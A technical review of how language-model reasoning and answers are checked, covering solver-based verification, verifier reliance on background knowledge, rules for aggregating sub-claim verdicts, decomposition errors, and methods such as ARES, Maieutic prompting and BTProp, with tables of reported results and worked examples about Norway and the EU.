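A solver also needs a safeguard against contradictory premises, because it tests an inference by adding the negation of the conclusion to the premises and looking for a contradiction. Ansari and Liza (2026) point out in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* that premises which already contradict each other will therefore entail anything. If a model wrote both that Norway is in the EU and that it is not, the solver could derive that Norway has a vote in the US Senate. Ansari and Liza do not count such cases as successes, and VeriCoT discards a proposed premise that contradicts what it has accepted.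 But most false premises contradict nothing else in the argument, just as "Norway is a member of the EU" is consistent with "Every member state has a vote".

Feng and colleagues make the same point with the premise "the sky is purple", which a solver would accept. They therefore have a language model judge separately whether the supplied text supports each premise drawn from it, and whether each common-sense premise is acceptable in context. Across three tasks, the judge approved 87% to 96% of the premises from texts and 84% to 93% of the common-sense ones, with the lowest common-sense rate in tax law. Because the judge is a model, it would not catch a misconception it shared with the premise writer.

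The table gives the main results, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet doing the reasoning and running the system.

| Task | Reasoning that passed | Correct answers when it passed | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, logic puzzles | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| SARA, tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |
| BioASQ, biomedicine | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |

In all three tasks, an answer that passes the check is more likely to be correct, but the increase is 18 percentage points for the logic puzzles and only 3 for biomedicine. This may be because the puzzles come with all the facts and rules needed to solve them, so a model has little to recall incorrectly. The tasks also differ in how easily their sentences translate into logic, which could contribute to the gap.

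Most reasoning fails the check, even though most of the answers are correct. Ansari and Liza found something similar in 386 derivations written by people, of which only 202 met all their criteria. In these derivations, 230 steps did not follow from the premises the writers had cited, but 191 of them did follow once the solver had every premise in the problem, so the writers had usually just left out a premise. Of the other 39 steps, 21 were reasoning errors, 11 were translation errors and 7 were dataset errors.

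Translation is a weak point for any method of this kind. Ansari and Liza read 50 translated steps that had passed and judged 46 faithful. In the other four, the solver had accepted a formula that did not match the original sentence. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT proves only that the translated reasoning follows from the premises it lists, and does not guarantee that the translation or the premises are correct.

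### Do verifiers rely on their own background knowledge?

A solver uses only the formulas it receives, but a language model also draws on its own knowledge. A language model used as a verifier might reject the argument about the Council because Norway is outside the EU. The answer is indeed wrong, but the inference is valid, so the verifier would have misjudged the entailment. The same reliance on outside knowledge could lead it to accept an invalid argument for a conclusion that sounds true.

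Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, found both effects. They gave models syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion, and asked only whether each was valid. When Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, answered without reasoning first, it got these shares right:

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
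|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid argument | 68% | 98% |

On average, the model's accuracy was 35 percentage points higher when judging by plausibility would have given the right verdict. Letting the model reason step by step reduced the gap to about 10 points. For Qwen3-14B, a newer model, the gap fell from 21 points to 1. Adding the pattern that represents plausibility to a model's internal activity could also change its verdicts on validity, which suggests that the model partly confuses plausibility with validity.

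Other results suggest that the strongest models have largely overcome this. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. The gap was below 2 points for the four most accurate models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reached 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model.

That last figure probably overstates the influence of belief. Half of the syllogisms used nonsense words, and the researchers counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. Given their totals, a model that called every argument invalid would show a gap of about 52 points even if it had no beliefs. Llama 3.2 3B came close to this, recognising only 16% of the valid arguments. The small gaps at the top are more trustworthy, because those models were almost always right about both kinds of syllogism.

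A verifier's background knowledge can also affect the support check. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked verifiers to judge claims and cite the sentences they used. The researchers deleted those sentences, asked again and repeated the process four times. A verifier that relied only on the evidence should soon answer that it lacks enough information. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the verifiers kept on FEVER, a collection of claims about facts in Wikipedia.

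| Verifier | After one deletion | After four deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25% | 2% |

The figures after one deletion are hard to interpret because another sentence in the document may support the same claim. This is less likely after four deletions, but two of the verifiers still gave many correct verdicts. On claims from scientific papers, all four verifiers kept less than 7% of their accuracy after four deletions. They may have had less stored knowledge about these claims, or the paper abstracts may have had no relevant sentences left.

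Ordinary training made the problem much worse. After Deng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on claims with their evidence, its accuracy on FEVER rose from 83% to 96%, but it kept 89% of that accuracy after four deletions. Background knowledge may not be the only reason. They had excluded claims whose correct label was "not enough information", so the model was not trained to give that verdict. When they added copies of the training examples with the evidence removed and "not enough information" as the correct label, the model kept less than 1% of its accuracy after a single deletion, and its accuracy with the evidence in place stayed at 96%.

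An experiment in *(Fact) Check Your Bias* by Bakke and Heggelund (2025) is harder to interpret. They had Llama 3.1 write supporting, opposing or neutral texts about a claim and used these to search for evidence. About half of the evidence was unique to each approach, yet the final verdicts hardly changed. The verifier may have relied on what it had learned in training, or the evidence shared by the searches may have been enough to settle most claims. Without any evidence, the same model still gave a verdict on roughly half the claims, so it can judge some claims from memory.

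Smaller models trained specifically for NLI make similar-looking mistakes, but the cause may be different. In *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, Li, Wu and Cui (2026) used one to check whether Wikipedia sentences entailed sub-claims. It was right 92.8% of the time, but it wrongly accepted 43% of definitions that belonged to other sentences. For example, it accepted "Timothée Chalamet is an actor" from a sentence about how "he" began his acting career. Li and colleagues attribute this to world knowledge and to linking the pronoun with the name. But the model may have matched "acting" with "actor" and ignored the name, in which case it would have accepted the same claim about anyone. Testing the claim with another name would help distinguish these explanations.

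A verifier that ignores a detail can do as much harm as one that supplies a detail from memory. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) changed dates in the passages that models used to answer questions. If a model still gave the original date, they concluded that it had answered from memory. An NLI verifier did no better than chance at telling these answers from those based on the passages, for any of the six models. For one model, they examined 35 answers from memory. None of the cited passages contained the date in the answer, yet the verifier gave these answers a higher average entailment score (0.33) than the answers based on the passages (0.21).

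With only 35 cases, the order of those two averages means little. But both are low on a scale from 0 to 1, so the verifier also gave low scores to answers that the passages supported. Three other NLI models distinguished the two kinds of answer no better. A verifier this insensitive to dates could accept a sub-claim with the wrong year even when the correct year is in the evidence.

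## How does a false sub-claim change the verdict on the whole answer?

The harm that one false sub-claim can do depends heavily on how the checker combines its judgements. Zheng and Lee write the strictest rule, under which every sub-claim must pass, as

V = v₁ ∧ v₂ ∧ … ∧ vₚ

where v₁ to vₚ are the verdicts on the sub-claims, V is the verdict on the whole and ∧ means "and". FActScore instead averages the verdicts.

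### The arithmetic of aggregation

Suppose a correct answer yields ten sub-claims, and the decomposer corrupts each one independently with probability 2%. The probability that all ten are intact is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. The other 18% of such answers contain at least one corrupted sub-claim, and under the strict rule a single rejected sub-claim fails the answer. The table shows how this share grows. Its last column matches the average length of the biographies in the DnDScore tests.

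| Corrupted sub-claims | Answers affected, 3 sub-claims | 10 sub-claims | 43 sub-claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 35% |
| 2% | 6% | 18% | 58% |
| 4% | 12% | 34% | 83% |

A rate of 2% is realistic, though perhaps a little high for false facts alone. In *CLATTER*, Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025) manually checked how two reasoning models split 40 claims, and found that 2% to 4% of the sub-claims did not follow from the original claim. Some of these may still have been true, and a verifier could accept those without changing the verdict. So 18% is an upper limit on the false rejections that a 2% rate could cause.

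If the score is the average over sub-claims, one failed sub-claim in ten lowers it by 0.1, and at a 2% error rate the expected loss is only 0.02. But real mistakes in the answer lower the score just as little. An answer that wrongly says Norway has a vote in the Council of the EU, and adds nine true details about the Council, still scores 0.9. Trivial sub-claims raise the score further. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) shows a decomposer extracting "I am an AI language model" from an answer about a Russian fighter jet. Ten more sub-claims like that, if they all passed, would raise the Norway answer's score to 0.95.

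Some rules fall between these two. Hu and colleagues' own system gives each sub-claim a score from 0 to 1, takes the harmonic mean and accepts the answer if the result is above 0.5. The harmonic mean is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so one low score reduces it sharply. Nine sub-claims at 0.95 and one at 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.86 but a harmonic mean of 0.34, so the answer fails. If the lowest score is 0.10 instead, the harmonic mean is 0.51 and the answer just passes.

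A rule can also weight sub-claims by their content. Kartáč and colleagues rate how much harm each veterinary sub-claim could do if it were wrong, from 1 (none) to 5 (direct harm to the patient), and raise the rating to the power 2.426 to get its weight. In a passage with one sub-claim at each level, wrongly rejecting a drug dose at level 5 removes half the score, while wrongly rejecting a remark about statistical methods at level 1 removes about 1%.

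### The strict rule with an imperfect verifier

Mistakes by the verifier add up in the same way as mistakes by the decomposer. Huang (2026), in *Atomic-SNLI*, split the hypotheses in SNLI, a large NLI dataset of short sentence pairs, into single facts. When a premise entails a whole hypothesis, it must also entail each fact in it, so the strict rule should lose nothing. With a small NLI model as the verifier, it lost a great deal:

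| How the model judged the hypothesis | Entailed hypotheses accepted, two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| As a whole sentence | 81% | 69% |
| By its facts, all must pass | 49% | 21% |
| By its facts, adding up the probabilities | 65% | 45% |

The strict rule rarely accepted a hypothesis wrongly, and with three facts it never did. An alternative rule, which adds up the model's probabilities for each label across the facts and chooses the label with the highest total, recovered some of the entailed hypotheses that the strict rule had rejected. But it also wrongly accepted more hypotheses, and with three facts only 72% of those it accepted were entailed. The three-fact data include only 29 entailed hypotheses, compared with 257 for two facts, so the two-fact results are more reliable.

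The model accepted 91% of entailed hypotheses that contained only one fact. If it had accepted each fact independently at that rate, it would have accepted 82% of two-fact hypotheses and 74% of three-fact ones. The actual rates were lower, perhaps because facts cut out of a longer sentence are harder to judge or because the decomposer damaged some of them.

### False acceptance or false rejection?

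With extracted sub-claims, whether the checker wrongly rejects or wrongly accepts an answer depends on whether the decomposer adds a mistake or removes one. If it adds a false fact to a correct answer, a good verifier rejects that sub-claim and the answer fails. This can happen even when the decomposer invents nothing, because splitting a true statement can produce false ones. In another of Hu and colleagues' examples, an answer correctly describes the Arctic Ocean as surrounded by North America, Europe and Asia. The decomposer split this into three sub-claims, one of which places the ocean within the land masses of North America alone. All three are false if read literally.

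A decomposer can also remove the error that the check is meant to catch. Hu and colleagues quote a claim that President Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Rizal died in 1896, almost half a century before either was founded. The decomposer produced four sub-claims, each a denial that one of the men founded one of the institutions. All four are true, so a perfect verifier would pass them all and the strict rule would accept a false claim. This is an extreme case of Zheng and Lee's warning that a bad decomposition can lead to the wrong verdict even if the verifier judges every sub-claim correctly.

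Omissions can also change the verdict. A decomposer received the claim that other countries had proved the US drug regulator wrong to withdraw approval of hydroxychloroquine for COVID. It extracted "Other countries have proved something" and two background statements, but left out the assertion that the regulator was wrong. Decomposition can also drop a causal link. Another claim was that France cancelled Pakistani visas because Imran Khan, then Pakistan's prime minister, had criticized the French president. The sub-claims included the cancelled visas and some deportations but not the reason, so a verifier could accept them regardless of why France cancelled the visas.

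*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covers for ensuring that splitting a claim preserves its truth. Splitting too little can also cause errors. Magomere and colleagues found that when a decomposer left a statement with several parts unsplit, their verifier tended to accept the whole statement on evidence for only part of it.

The strict rule makes it easier to reject a correct answer than to accept a wrong one. A correct answer fails if the verifier wrongly rejects a single sub-claim, but a wrong answer passes only if the verifier misses every false sub-claim. If a verifier misses 20% of false sub-claims, an answer with one false sub-claim passes 20% of the time, and an answer with three passes 0.8% of the time if the misses are independent.

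When the premises are generated, the effect on the verdict depends on what the false premise supports. The earlier Norway and Canada examples ended in a false acceptance and a false rejection, but a false premise can also support a right answer. "Canada has 60 million inhabitants" and "Poland has 37 million inhabitants" entail that Canada has more people. The first premise is false, but the conclusion is true. A checker that tests only the inference therefore reaches the right verdict through a bad argument. A checker that also tests the premises rejects the argument, and the right answer fails unless the model can find a better argument for it.

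Entailer reduces that risk by attempting six proofs, but a wrong answer then needs only one accepted argument to pass. Suppose each attempt to argue for a wrong answer has a 5% chance of producing a false argument that the checker accepts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of six succeeds is 26%.

### Errors that come in groups

Most of these calculations assume that errors are independent, and Huang acknowledges that the facts within one hypothesis may not be. Errors in sub-claims probably aren't independent either, since one model usually writes all of them from the same text. If the model takes "he" in a biography to mean the wrong man, it may attach the wrong name to every later sentence. A model that has learned that Canada has 31 million inhabitants could reuse the figure to calculate the country's population density or its place in a ranking.

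Grouping errors in the same answers changes how many answers are affected and how badly. If each of ten sub-claims has a 2% chance of corruption, the share of answers with at least one corrupted sub-claim can range from 2%, if all ten always go wrong together, to 20%, if no answer contains more than one error. Independent errors give 18%, which is near the top of this range, so grouping will often reduce the number of affected answers. But it also lowers the score of each affected answer more. If the checker averages sub-claim scores, a correct answer whose ten sub-claims all go wrong together drops from 1 to 0.

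A false sub-claim matters more when the decomposer and the verifier make the same mistakes. Suppose a model writes a false sub-claim for 5% of answers, and a separate verifier misses one in ten of them. Then false sub-claims pass the check for 0.5% of answers. If the verifier is the same model and accepts everything it wrote, they pass for all 5%. Repeating the check with that model would not help much. Three independent checks that each miss a tenth of false sub-claims would all miss the same one only 0.1% of the time. But if a model wrongly classifies Norway as an EU member, three checks by that model are likely to agree.

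### Chains, where one sub-claim rests on another

In a chain of reasoning, an early mistake can spoil every later step that depends on it. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, illustrate this with a piece of algebra. The problem gives x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, and three things go wrong:

- The model copies the fraction as 3/5. You and colleagues call such a step ungrounded, because it disagrees with the information supplied.
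- From x/(3x − 7) = 3/5 it derives 5x = 9x − 20, where the last number should be 21. This step is invalid.
- From 5x = 9x − 20 it correctly derives x = 5. The derivation is valid, but the result is wrong because of what came before. This is a propagated error.

A checker that assumes all the earlier steps are correct will approve x = 5. In a chain of ten steps where each depends on the one before, such a checker might mark only the second step as wrong and give the chain an average score of 0.9, although only the first step is sound.

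ARES, a method from You et al., judges each step using only the earlier steps it has found sound. It starts from *base claims*, which come with the problem, and checks the *derived claims*, which the model added. Another model scores how strongly the premises entail a claim, from 0 to 1. For instance, it might give 0.85 to "Sarah is going for an evening run" if the premises say that she put on running shoes and stretched at sunset.

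Since these scores are seldom exactly 0 or 1, ARES can't simply sort the earlier steps into sound and unsound. It considers every possible selection of them, and gives more weight to the likelier selections. The *entailment stability score* of a derived claim is

τ = Σ Pr(α) × E(α, claim)

where α is one selection of earlier claims, Pr(α) is the probability of that selection, and E is the score for how strongly the selected claims entail the claim under test.

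The earlier Norway argument illustrates the effect, here with invented scores. The base claims are that every EU member has a vote in the Council and that Norway belongs to the European Economic Area. From these the model derives that Norway is an EU member. This claim gets an entailment score of 0.10, because most countries in the Area are EU members but belonging to the Area doesn't establish EU membership. The model then derives that Norway has a vote in the Council, which scores 0.98 if the EU membership claim is among the selected premises and 0.02 if it isn't. The stability score of this conclusion is 0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.02, or about 0.12. A checker that assumed the EU membership claim was true would have scored the conclusion 0.98.

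The number of selections doubles with every additional claim, so ARES estimates the score by sampling:

1. Include each base claim with the probability of truth that the user has assigned to it.
2. Score how strongly the included claims entail the next derived claim.
3. Include that derived claim with a probability equal to its score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to the end of the chain.

ARES averages each derived claim's scores over many such runs to get an estimate for that claim. If the estimate falls below a threshold set on other examples, ARES marks the claim as an error.

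The "guarantee" in the paper's title concerns the number of runs. For a chain with m derived claims, N runs are enough if

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate is within ε of the exact stability score. For ten derived claims, a margin of 0.1 and a 10% risk of failure, the formula requires 265 runs. In practice, ARES reuses the scores of selections it has already seen, and it needed only 3% to 31% of the samples the formula requires.

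This guarantee covers only the sampling error, so it would hold even if the entailment model were very inaccurate. It also doesn't cover the truth of the base claims, which You and colleagues assume some other process has established. If "Norway is a member of the EU" enters as a base claim with a probability of 1, ARES gives the conclusion 0.98. When premises are generated, ARES can therefore limit the spread of a false fact that arises within the chain, but another process has to catch one that enters as a base claim.

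The table compares ARES with two simpler checks, all using GPT-4o-mini. The measure is macro-F1, which balances missed errors against false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

| Test set | ARES | Judging each step from all earlier ones | Judging the whole chain at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench, mathematics | 0.640 | 0.596 | 0.643 |
| DeltaBench, long reasoning chains | 0.708 | 0.699 | 0.381 |
| ClaimTrees, artificial logic | 0.903 | 0.491 | 0.628 |
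| CaptainCookRecipes, cooking steps | 0.633 | 0.428 | 0.530 |

The largest gains are on ClaimTrees and CaptainCookRecipes, which You and colleagues built by removing something that later steps need, such as a rule or an ingredient. In one ClaimTrees example, a model derives the symbol SG from a rule that does not exist, then applies a real rule to SG. The check that relied on all earlier steps scored the second step 1, while ARES scored it 0. ARES also kept a macro-F1 of at least 0.89 on chains of up to 50 steps, where the other methods fell to 0.3–0.4.

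On the two datasets with more natural reasoning, ARES did little or no better than the best simple check. You et al. explain that propagated errors are less common there and that annotators did not always mark them. ARES also depends on a competent entailment model. With the much smaller Qwen3-4B, it led only on ClaimTrees.

In one further test, the best method depended on how the step scores were combined. You et al. gave each method pairs of chains from PRMBench, one correct and one altered to contain an error. When only the final step's score counted, ARES scored the correct chain higher in 66% of pairs, and no other method exceeded 31%. Rates that far below 50% suggest that many pairs tied and that ties counted as failures. When the scores were averaged over all steps, ARES reached 73%, but the check that relied on all earlier steps reached 79%.

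### The measured cost of splitting

Hu and colleagues tested whether splitting text into sub-claims improves the final verdict, combining three decomposition methods with three verifiers on four datasets. The models date from 2024, so the accuracy figures are mostly out of date, but few other studies vary the decomposer, the verifier and the text length together.

Splitting improved accuracy for some combinations of verifier, text and splitting method and reduced it for others. On single sentences from Wikipedia, a verifier called MiniCheck had a balanced accuracy of 80% when it judged each sentence whole, and between 71% and 77% after splitting, depending on the method. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on supported and unsupported texts, so guessing gives 50%. A weaker verifier, AlignScore, scored 55% on whole sentences and between 52% and 57% after splitting. On ChatGPT's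 answers to general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 65% without splitting, 67% with VeriScore's method and 58% with FActScore's, which splits text into smaller claims.

The results for long Bing Chat answers help explain such figures. FActScore's method split each answer into about 58 sub-claims. The error rates below are calculated from the precision and recall that Hu and colleagues report. An answer counts as "wrong" if at least one of its claims is refuted.

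| Verifier | What it judged | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole answer | 16% | 74% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Sub-claims | 83% | 18% |
| MiniCheck | Whole answer | 77% | 19% |
| MiniCheck | Sub-claims | 13% | 86% |

GPT-4o-mini was lenient when it checked whole answers, but after splitting it rejected five out of six right answers. This would be expected with 58 sub-claims and a rule that penalizes low scores. Splitting made MiniCheck more lenient, perhaps because short, vague sub-claims were easy to match with some search result, whereas a whole answer rarely matched any single one. Splitting did not make either checker better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since balanced accuracy stayed between 49% and 55% throughout.

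Hu and colleagues explain the mixed results as a trade-off. A verifier is more accurate on a simpler sub-claim than on the whole text, but splitting the text introduces decomposition errors. It also requires a search for evidence for each sub-claim instead of one search for the whole text, and any of these searches can go wrong. A strong verifier gains little from simpler texts, so the added errors are more likely to outweigh the gain.

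The two kinds of error were not measured separately, so the formula is more of a sketch than a tested model. But the results of an experiment with 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences fit it. For one-sentence texts, accuracy fell as the number of sub-claims rose. For longer texts, accuracy tended to rise and then fall, and was highest when there were no more sub-claims than sentences.

Other studies find that finer splitting is not reliably better. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that its verifiers did not perform best on the most finely split sub-claims. In one test by Eliav and colleagues, splitting alone slightly lowered accuracy on two of three datasets. *MiniCheck* (2024), the paper that introduced the verifier, used the strict rule and found that splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's performance, at two to four times the cost.

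How much of the damage comes from faulty sub-claims? Hu and colleagues looked at cases in which the verifier was right about the whole text and wrong after splitting, and sorted the faults into four types:

- **Omission:** the sub-claims leave out a central point, a key detail or a logical link.
- **Ambiguity:** a sub-claim contains a pronoun or vague phrase that nobody can interpret on its own.
- **Over-decomposition:** the decomposer repeats itself or cuts simple facts into too many pieces.
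- **Alteration:** the sub-claims contradict the text or add something to it.

False facts are mainly alteration errors, although the Arctic Ocean example shows that over-decomposition, or splitting a claim too finely, can also create them. GPT-4o then checked a larger set for these faults, and people agreed with it on 83% of a sample of 100. FActScore's method mostly over-decomposed, while VeriScore's tended to omit information.

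Hu and colleagues also had a model find and repair the faults before verification. With FActScore's method, this raised balanced accuracy from 58% to 67% on ChatGPT's answers and from 50% to 57% on Bing Chat's. With VeriScore's method, the gain was about one point for both. Faulty decomposition may therefore lower balanced accuracy by up to nine points. But the repair prompt also allowed the model to leave a text whole, so part of the improvement may come from splitting less often.

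### Evidence for each sub-claim, and labels that may be wrong

A verifier also needs the right evidence for each sub-claim. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) studies 399 rumours posted on Twitter during five breaking news events. GPT-3.5 split them into 1,169 sub-claims, which people then reviewed. Annotators used news articles from around the time of the event to label each sub-claim true, false or unverified, and marked the sentences that justified the label.

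Qwen3-14B then judged whether each rumour as a whole was true or false. The researchers left out unverified rumours, which made up 31% of the total. The prompt either repeated all the evidence for the rumour after every sub-claim or gave each sub-claim only the sentences that the annotators had marked for it. The researchers also varied the labels, using the annotators' labels, a model's predictions, or none. The figures are macro-F1 scores.

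| Labels on the sub-claims | All evidence repeated | Evidence matched to each sub-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, from annotators | 0.587 | 0.627 |
| None | 0.581 | 0.549 |
| Predicted by Qwen3-14B | 0.434 | 0.596 |
| Predicted by a graph neural network | 0.442 | 0.584 |

Without splitting, Qwen3-14B scored 0.564. Only correct labels combined with matched evidence clearly improved on this. Correct labels with repeated evidence raised macro-F1, but the gain could be due to chance. On a larger fact-checking dataset, where the researchers had neither labels nor matched evidence, splitting lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

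Wrong labels lowered the score much more when the prompt repeated all the evidence. Replacing correct labels with Qwen3-14B's predictions lowered the score by 0.15 with repeated evidence and by 0.03 with matched evidence. The matched sentences may have helped the model detect wrong labels. The comparison is not exact, because the scores for predicted labels seem to come from a smaller test set than the scores for correct ones.

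Even with correct labels and matched evidence, the verdicts were far from perfect. This supports Zheng and Lee's warning, although the errors could also come from how the model combined the labels. Akhter and colleagues had Qwen3-14B combine them and did not compare this with a fixed rule. Current models can combine labels under a simple rule, since the reasoning models that Eliav and colleagues examined never misapplied the strict rule.

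Akhter and colleagues also conclude that a verifier does less harm by abstaining than by giving a confident wrong label. Their evidence is a comparison of the two models that predicted labels:

| | Qwen3-14B | Graph neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 on sub-claims | 0.569 | 0.458 |
| Sub-claims labelled "unverified" | 15.8% | 35.0% |
| False sub-claims it recognised | 31.4% | 3.9% |
| "False" labels that were correct | 27.6% | 15.4% |

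The graph neural network, which works on a graph of linked tweets and news articles, was clearly worse at judging sub-claims. Yet with matched evidence, its labels led to almost the same score for whole rumours, 0.584 against 0.596. Akhter and colleagues attribute this to its cautious labelling, since an "unverified" label leaves the question open, while a wrong "false" label misleads the final judge.

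The explanation is plausible, but the support for it is indirect. The network's score varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.12, and its labels were not clearly better than Qwen3-14B's. The two models also differ in much more than their readiness to abstain. A cleaner test would change one model's wrong labels to "unverified" and measure the difference. Because the strict rule fails an answer for an unverified sub-claim just as it does for a false one, abstaining would help only under an aggregation rule that excluded unverified sub-claims or gave them partial credit.

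### No direct test with planted facts

A limited search found no experiment that puts false facts in an answer's sub-claims, leaves the answer itself unchanged, and measures how often the verdict changes. *Core* (2024) uses a similar method, in which a model rewrites true sub-claims to make them false and these are then merged into a new biography. But this apparently puts the false facts in the answer itself, so a lower score would be correct.

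Kartáč and colleagues corrected the 11 flawed decompositions found in their audit of 120 passages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores of those 11 passages changed by 0.07 on average (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.12), and only three changed by more than 0.1. Averaged over all 120 passages, the change was 0.006. This is the most direct measurement of how bad sub-claims affect scores, and the effect is small. However, none of the 11 flaws was an invented fact, and the system reports a weighted average, which reduces the effect of individual errors. Under the strict rule, a single changed judgement could have reversed the verdict on a passage.

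The wrong labels in Akhter and colleagues' experiment are only a stand-in for false facts. A wrong label is an incorrect judgement of a sound sub-claim, whereas a false fact makes the sub-claim itself wrong, even if the verifier judges it correctly. Under the strict rule the two can have the same effect, because only the pass or fail counts. They may differ when a model reads the sub-claims before giving its verdict, because the false statement itself can mislead the model. A false sub-claim can also misdirect the search for evidence, which a wrong label on a correct sub-claim would never do. For example, if a decomposer gives a wrestler another man's name, the search may return pages about the other man.

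## Can a model find false sub-claims from its own knowledge?

A model that writes a false sub-claim may also have learned facts that contradict it. For example, it might state that Norway is a member of the EU, yet name Norway when asked which Nordic countries are outside the EU. A checker could detect such contradictions without a knowledge source by prompting the model with related questions, but it would then have to determine which statement is false.

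Researchers call a model's verdict on a statement its *belief*. Entailer's search for further premises could only raise a statement's score, but consistency checks also use beliefs that count against the statement. These checks test whether a sub-claim is factual, not whether it is faithful to an answer.

### Maieutic prompting, an early version

In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 explain why a statement is true and also why it is false. For example, when prompted to explain why "War cannot have a tie" is true, it wrote that a war always has a victor and a loser. The method then treats each explanation as a new statement and prompts the model for reasons for and against it. It stops extending a branch once the model gives opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation. GPT-3 often failed this test, and labeled both "one comes before zero" and "one comes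 after zero" as true.

Each final statement gets a weight based on how firmly the model affirms or denies it. A small NLI model adds a link wherever one statement entails or contradicts another. A solver then labels every statement true or false, choosing the labels that satisfy the greatest total weight of beliefs and links.

Suppose the statement is "Norway has a vote in the Council of the EU". The model's reason for it is that Norway is in the EU, and its reason against it is that Norway is outside the EU, with illustrative weights of 0.3 and 0.8. The two reasons contradict each other, so the solver drops the one with the lower weight and rejects the statement. If the weights were swapped, it would accept the statement.

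GPT-3 is long obsolete, but one of the paper's checks is still informative. Human readers examined the explanations that the solver had labelled true for 50 questions it got wrong. All the explanations were factual in only 42% of these cases. In the rest, the most consistent set the solver could find still contained something the readers did not accept as fact.

### Belief Tree Propagation

Maieutic prompting takes a model's confidence largely at face value. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation*, treat it as unreliable evidence instead. Their method, BTProp, puts the statement under test at the root of a tree and generates related statements, its children, in three ways:

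- **Decomposition:** the model splits a statement with several facts into single facts.
- **Premises:** the model writes reasons for the statement if it judges it true, or against it if it judges it false.
- **Correction:** the model turns the statement into a question, answers the question several times and rewrites the statement to match each answer.

The model first tries to decompose the statement. If the statement contains only one fact, the model chooses between the other two methods. Child statements can have children of their own, to a depth of two in the experiments.

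BTProp then determines how each child is logically related to its parent. A decomposed statement is true exactly when all its children are true. For premises and corrections, an NLI model compares parent and child in both directions. Entailment in both directions means they are equivalent, entailment in one direction means one implies the other, and a contradiction in either direction means they can't both be true. BTProp discards a child if the NLI model finds both directions neutral.

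Comparing premises one at a time is a problem for arguments like the one about Norway's vote, where "Norway is a member of the EU" and "Every member state has a vote" entail the conclusion only together. A strict NLI model would label each premise neutral on its own, so BTProp would discard both. Checking such an argument would require making each premise the root of its own tree.

For most statements, the confidence score comes from asking the model "True or False?" and comparing the probabilities of the two words. BTProp treats whether the statement is actually true as a hidden variable behind the score. Hou and colleagues estimated how the score relates to the truth by running GPT-3.5 on 120 biographies whose sentences were already labeled. The first two columns of figures are theirs, and the last follows from them if a statement is equally likely to be true or false before it is scored.

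| Confidence score | Share of true statements | Share of false statements | Chance that a statement with this score is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 29% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 33% |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 40% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 38% |
| 0.9 or more | 0.65 | 0.32 | 67% |

GPT-3.5 gave almost a third of the false statements a score of at least 0.9. Even a score of 0.8 counts slightly against a statement, because such scores were more common among false statements than true ones. (The paper's text at one point gives 0.65 as the figure for high-scoring false statements, but the table has 0.32.)

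To combine the scores, BTProp works from the bottom of the tree to the root with the formula

β(z, u) = P(Sᵤ | Zᵤ = z) × Σ [ P(Z_children | Zᵤ = z) × Π β(Zᵥ, v) ]

Here u is a statement, Sᵤ is its confidence score, Zᵤ is its hidden truth value, and z is either true or false. β(z, u) is the probability of seeing the scores of u and all the statements below it if Zᵤ = z. The sum runs over every combination of true and false among u's children, and the product runs over each child v. For a statement without children, β is the entry in the table. If the root is equally likely to be true or false beforehand, the probability that it is true given the scores is β(true, root) divided by β(true, root) + β(false, root).

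### A worked example

The statement "Norway is a member of the EU and has a vote in the Council" decomposes into two children, one about membership and one about the vote. Suppose the model gives the parent and both children scores of 0.9 or more.

- If the parent is true, both children are true, and β is 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65, or about 0.275.
- If the parent is false, at least one child is false. BTProp treats the three possible combinations as equally likely and averages them: (0.65 × 0.32 + 0.32 × 0.65 + 0.32 × 0.32) / 3, or about 0.173. Multiplying by 0.32 for the parent's own score gives about 0.055.

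The probability that the statement is true is 0.275 / (0.275 + 0.055), or 83%. The parent's score alone would have given 67%.

Now suppose the model gives the child about the vote a score below 0.2.

- If the parent is true, β is 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.12, or about 0.051.
- If the parent is false, the average is (0.65 × 0.30 + 0.32 × 0.12 + 0.32 × 0.30) / 3, or about 0.110, and multiplying by 0.32 gives about 0.035.

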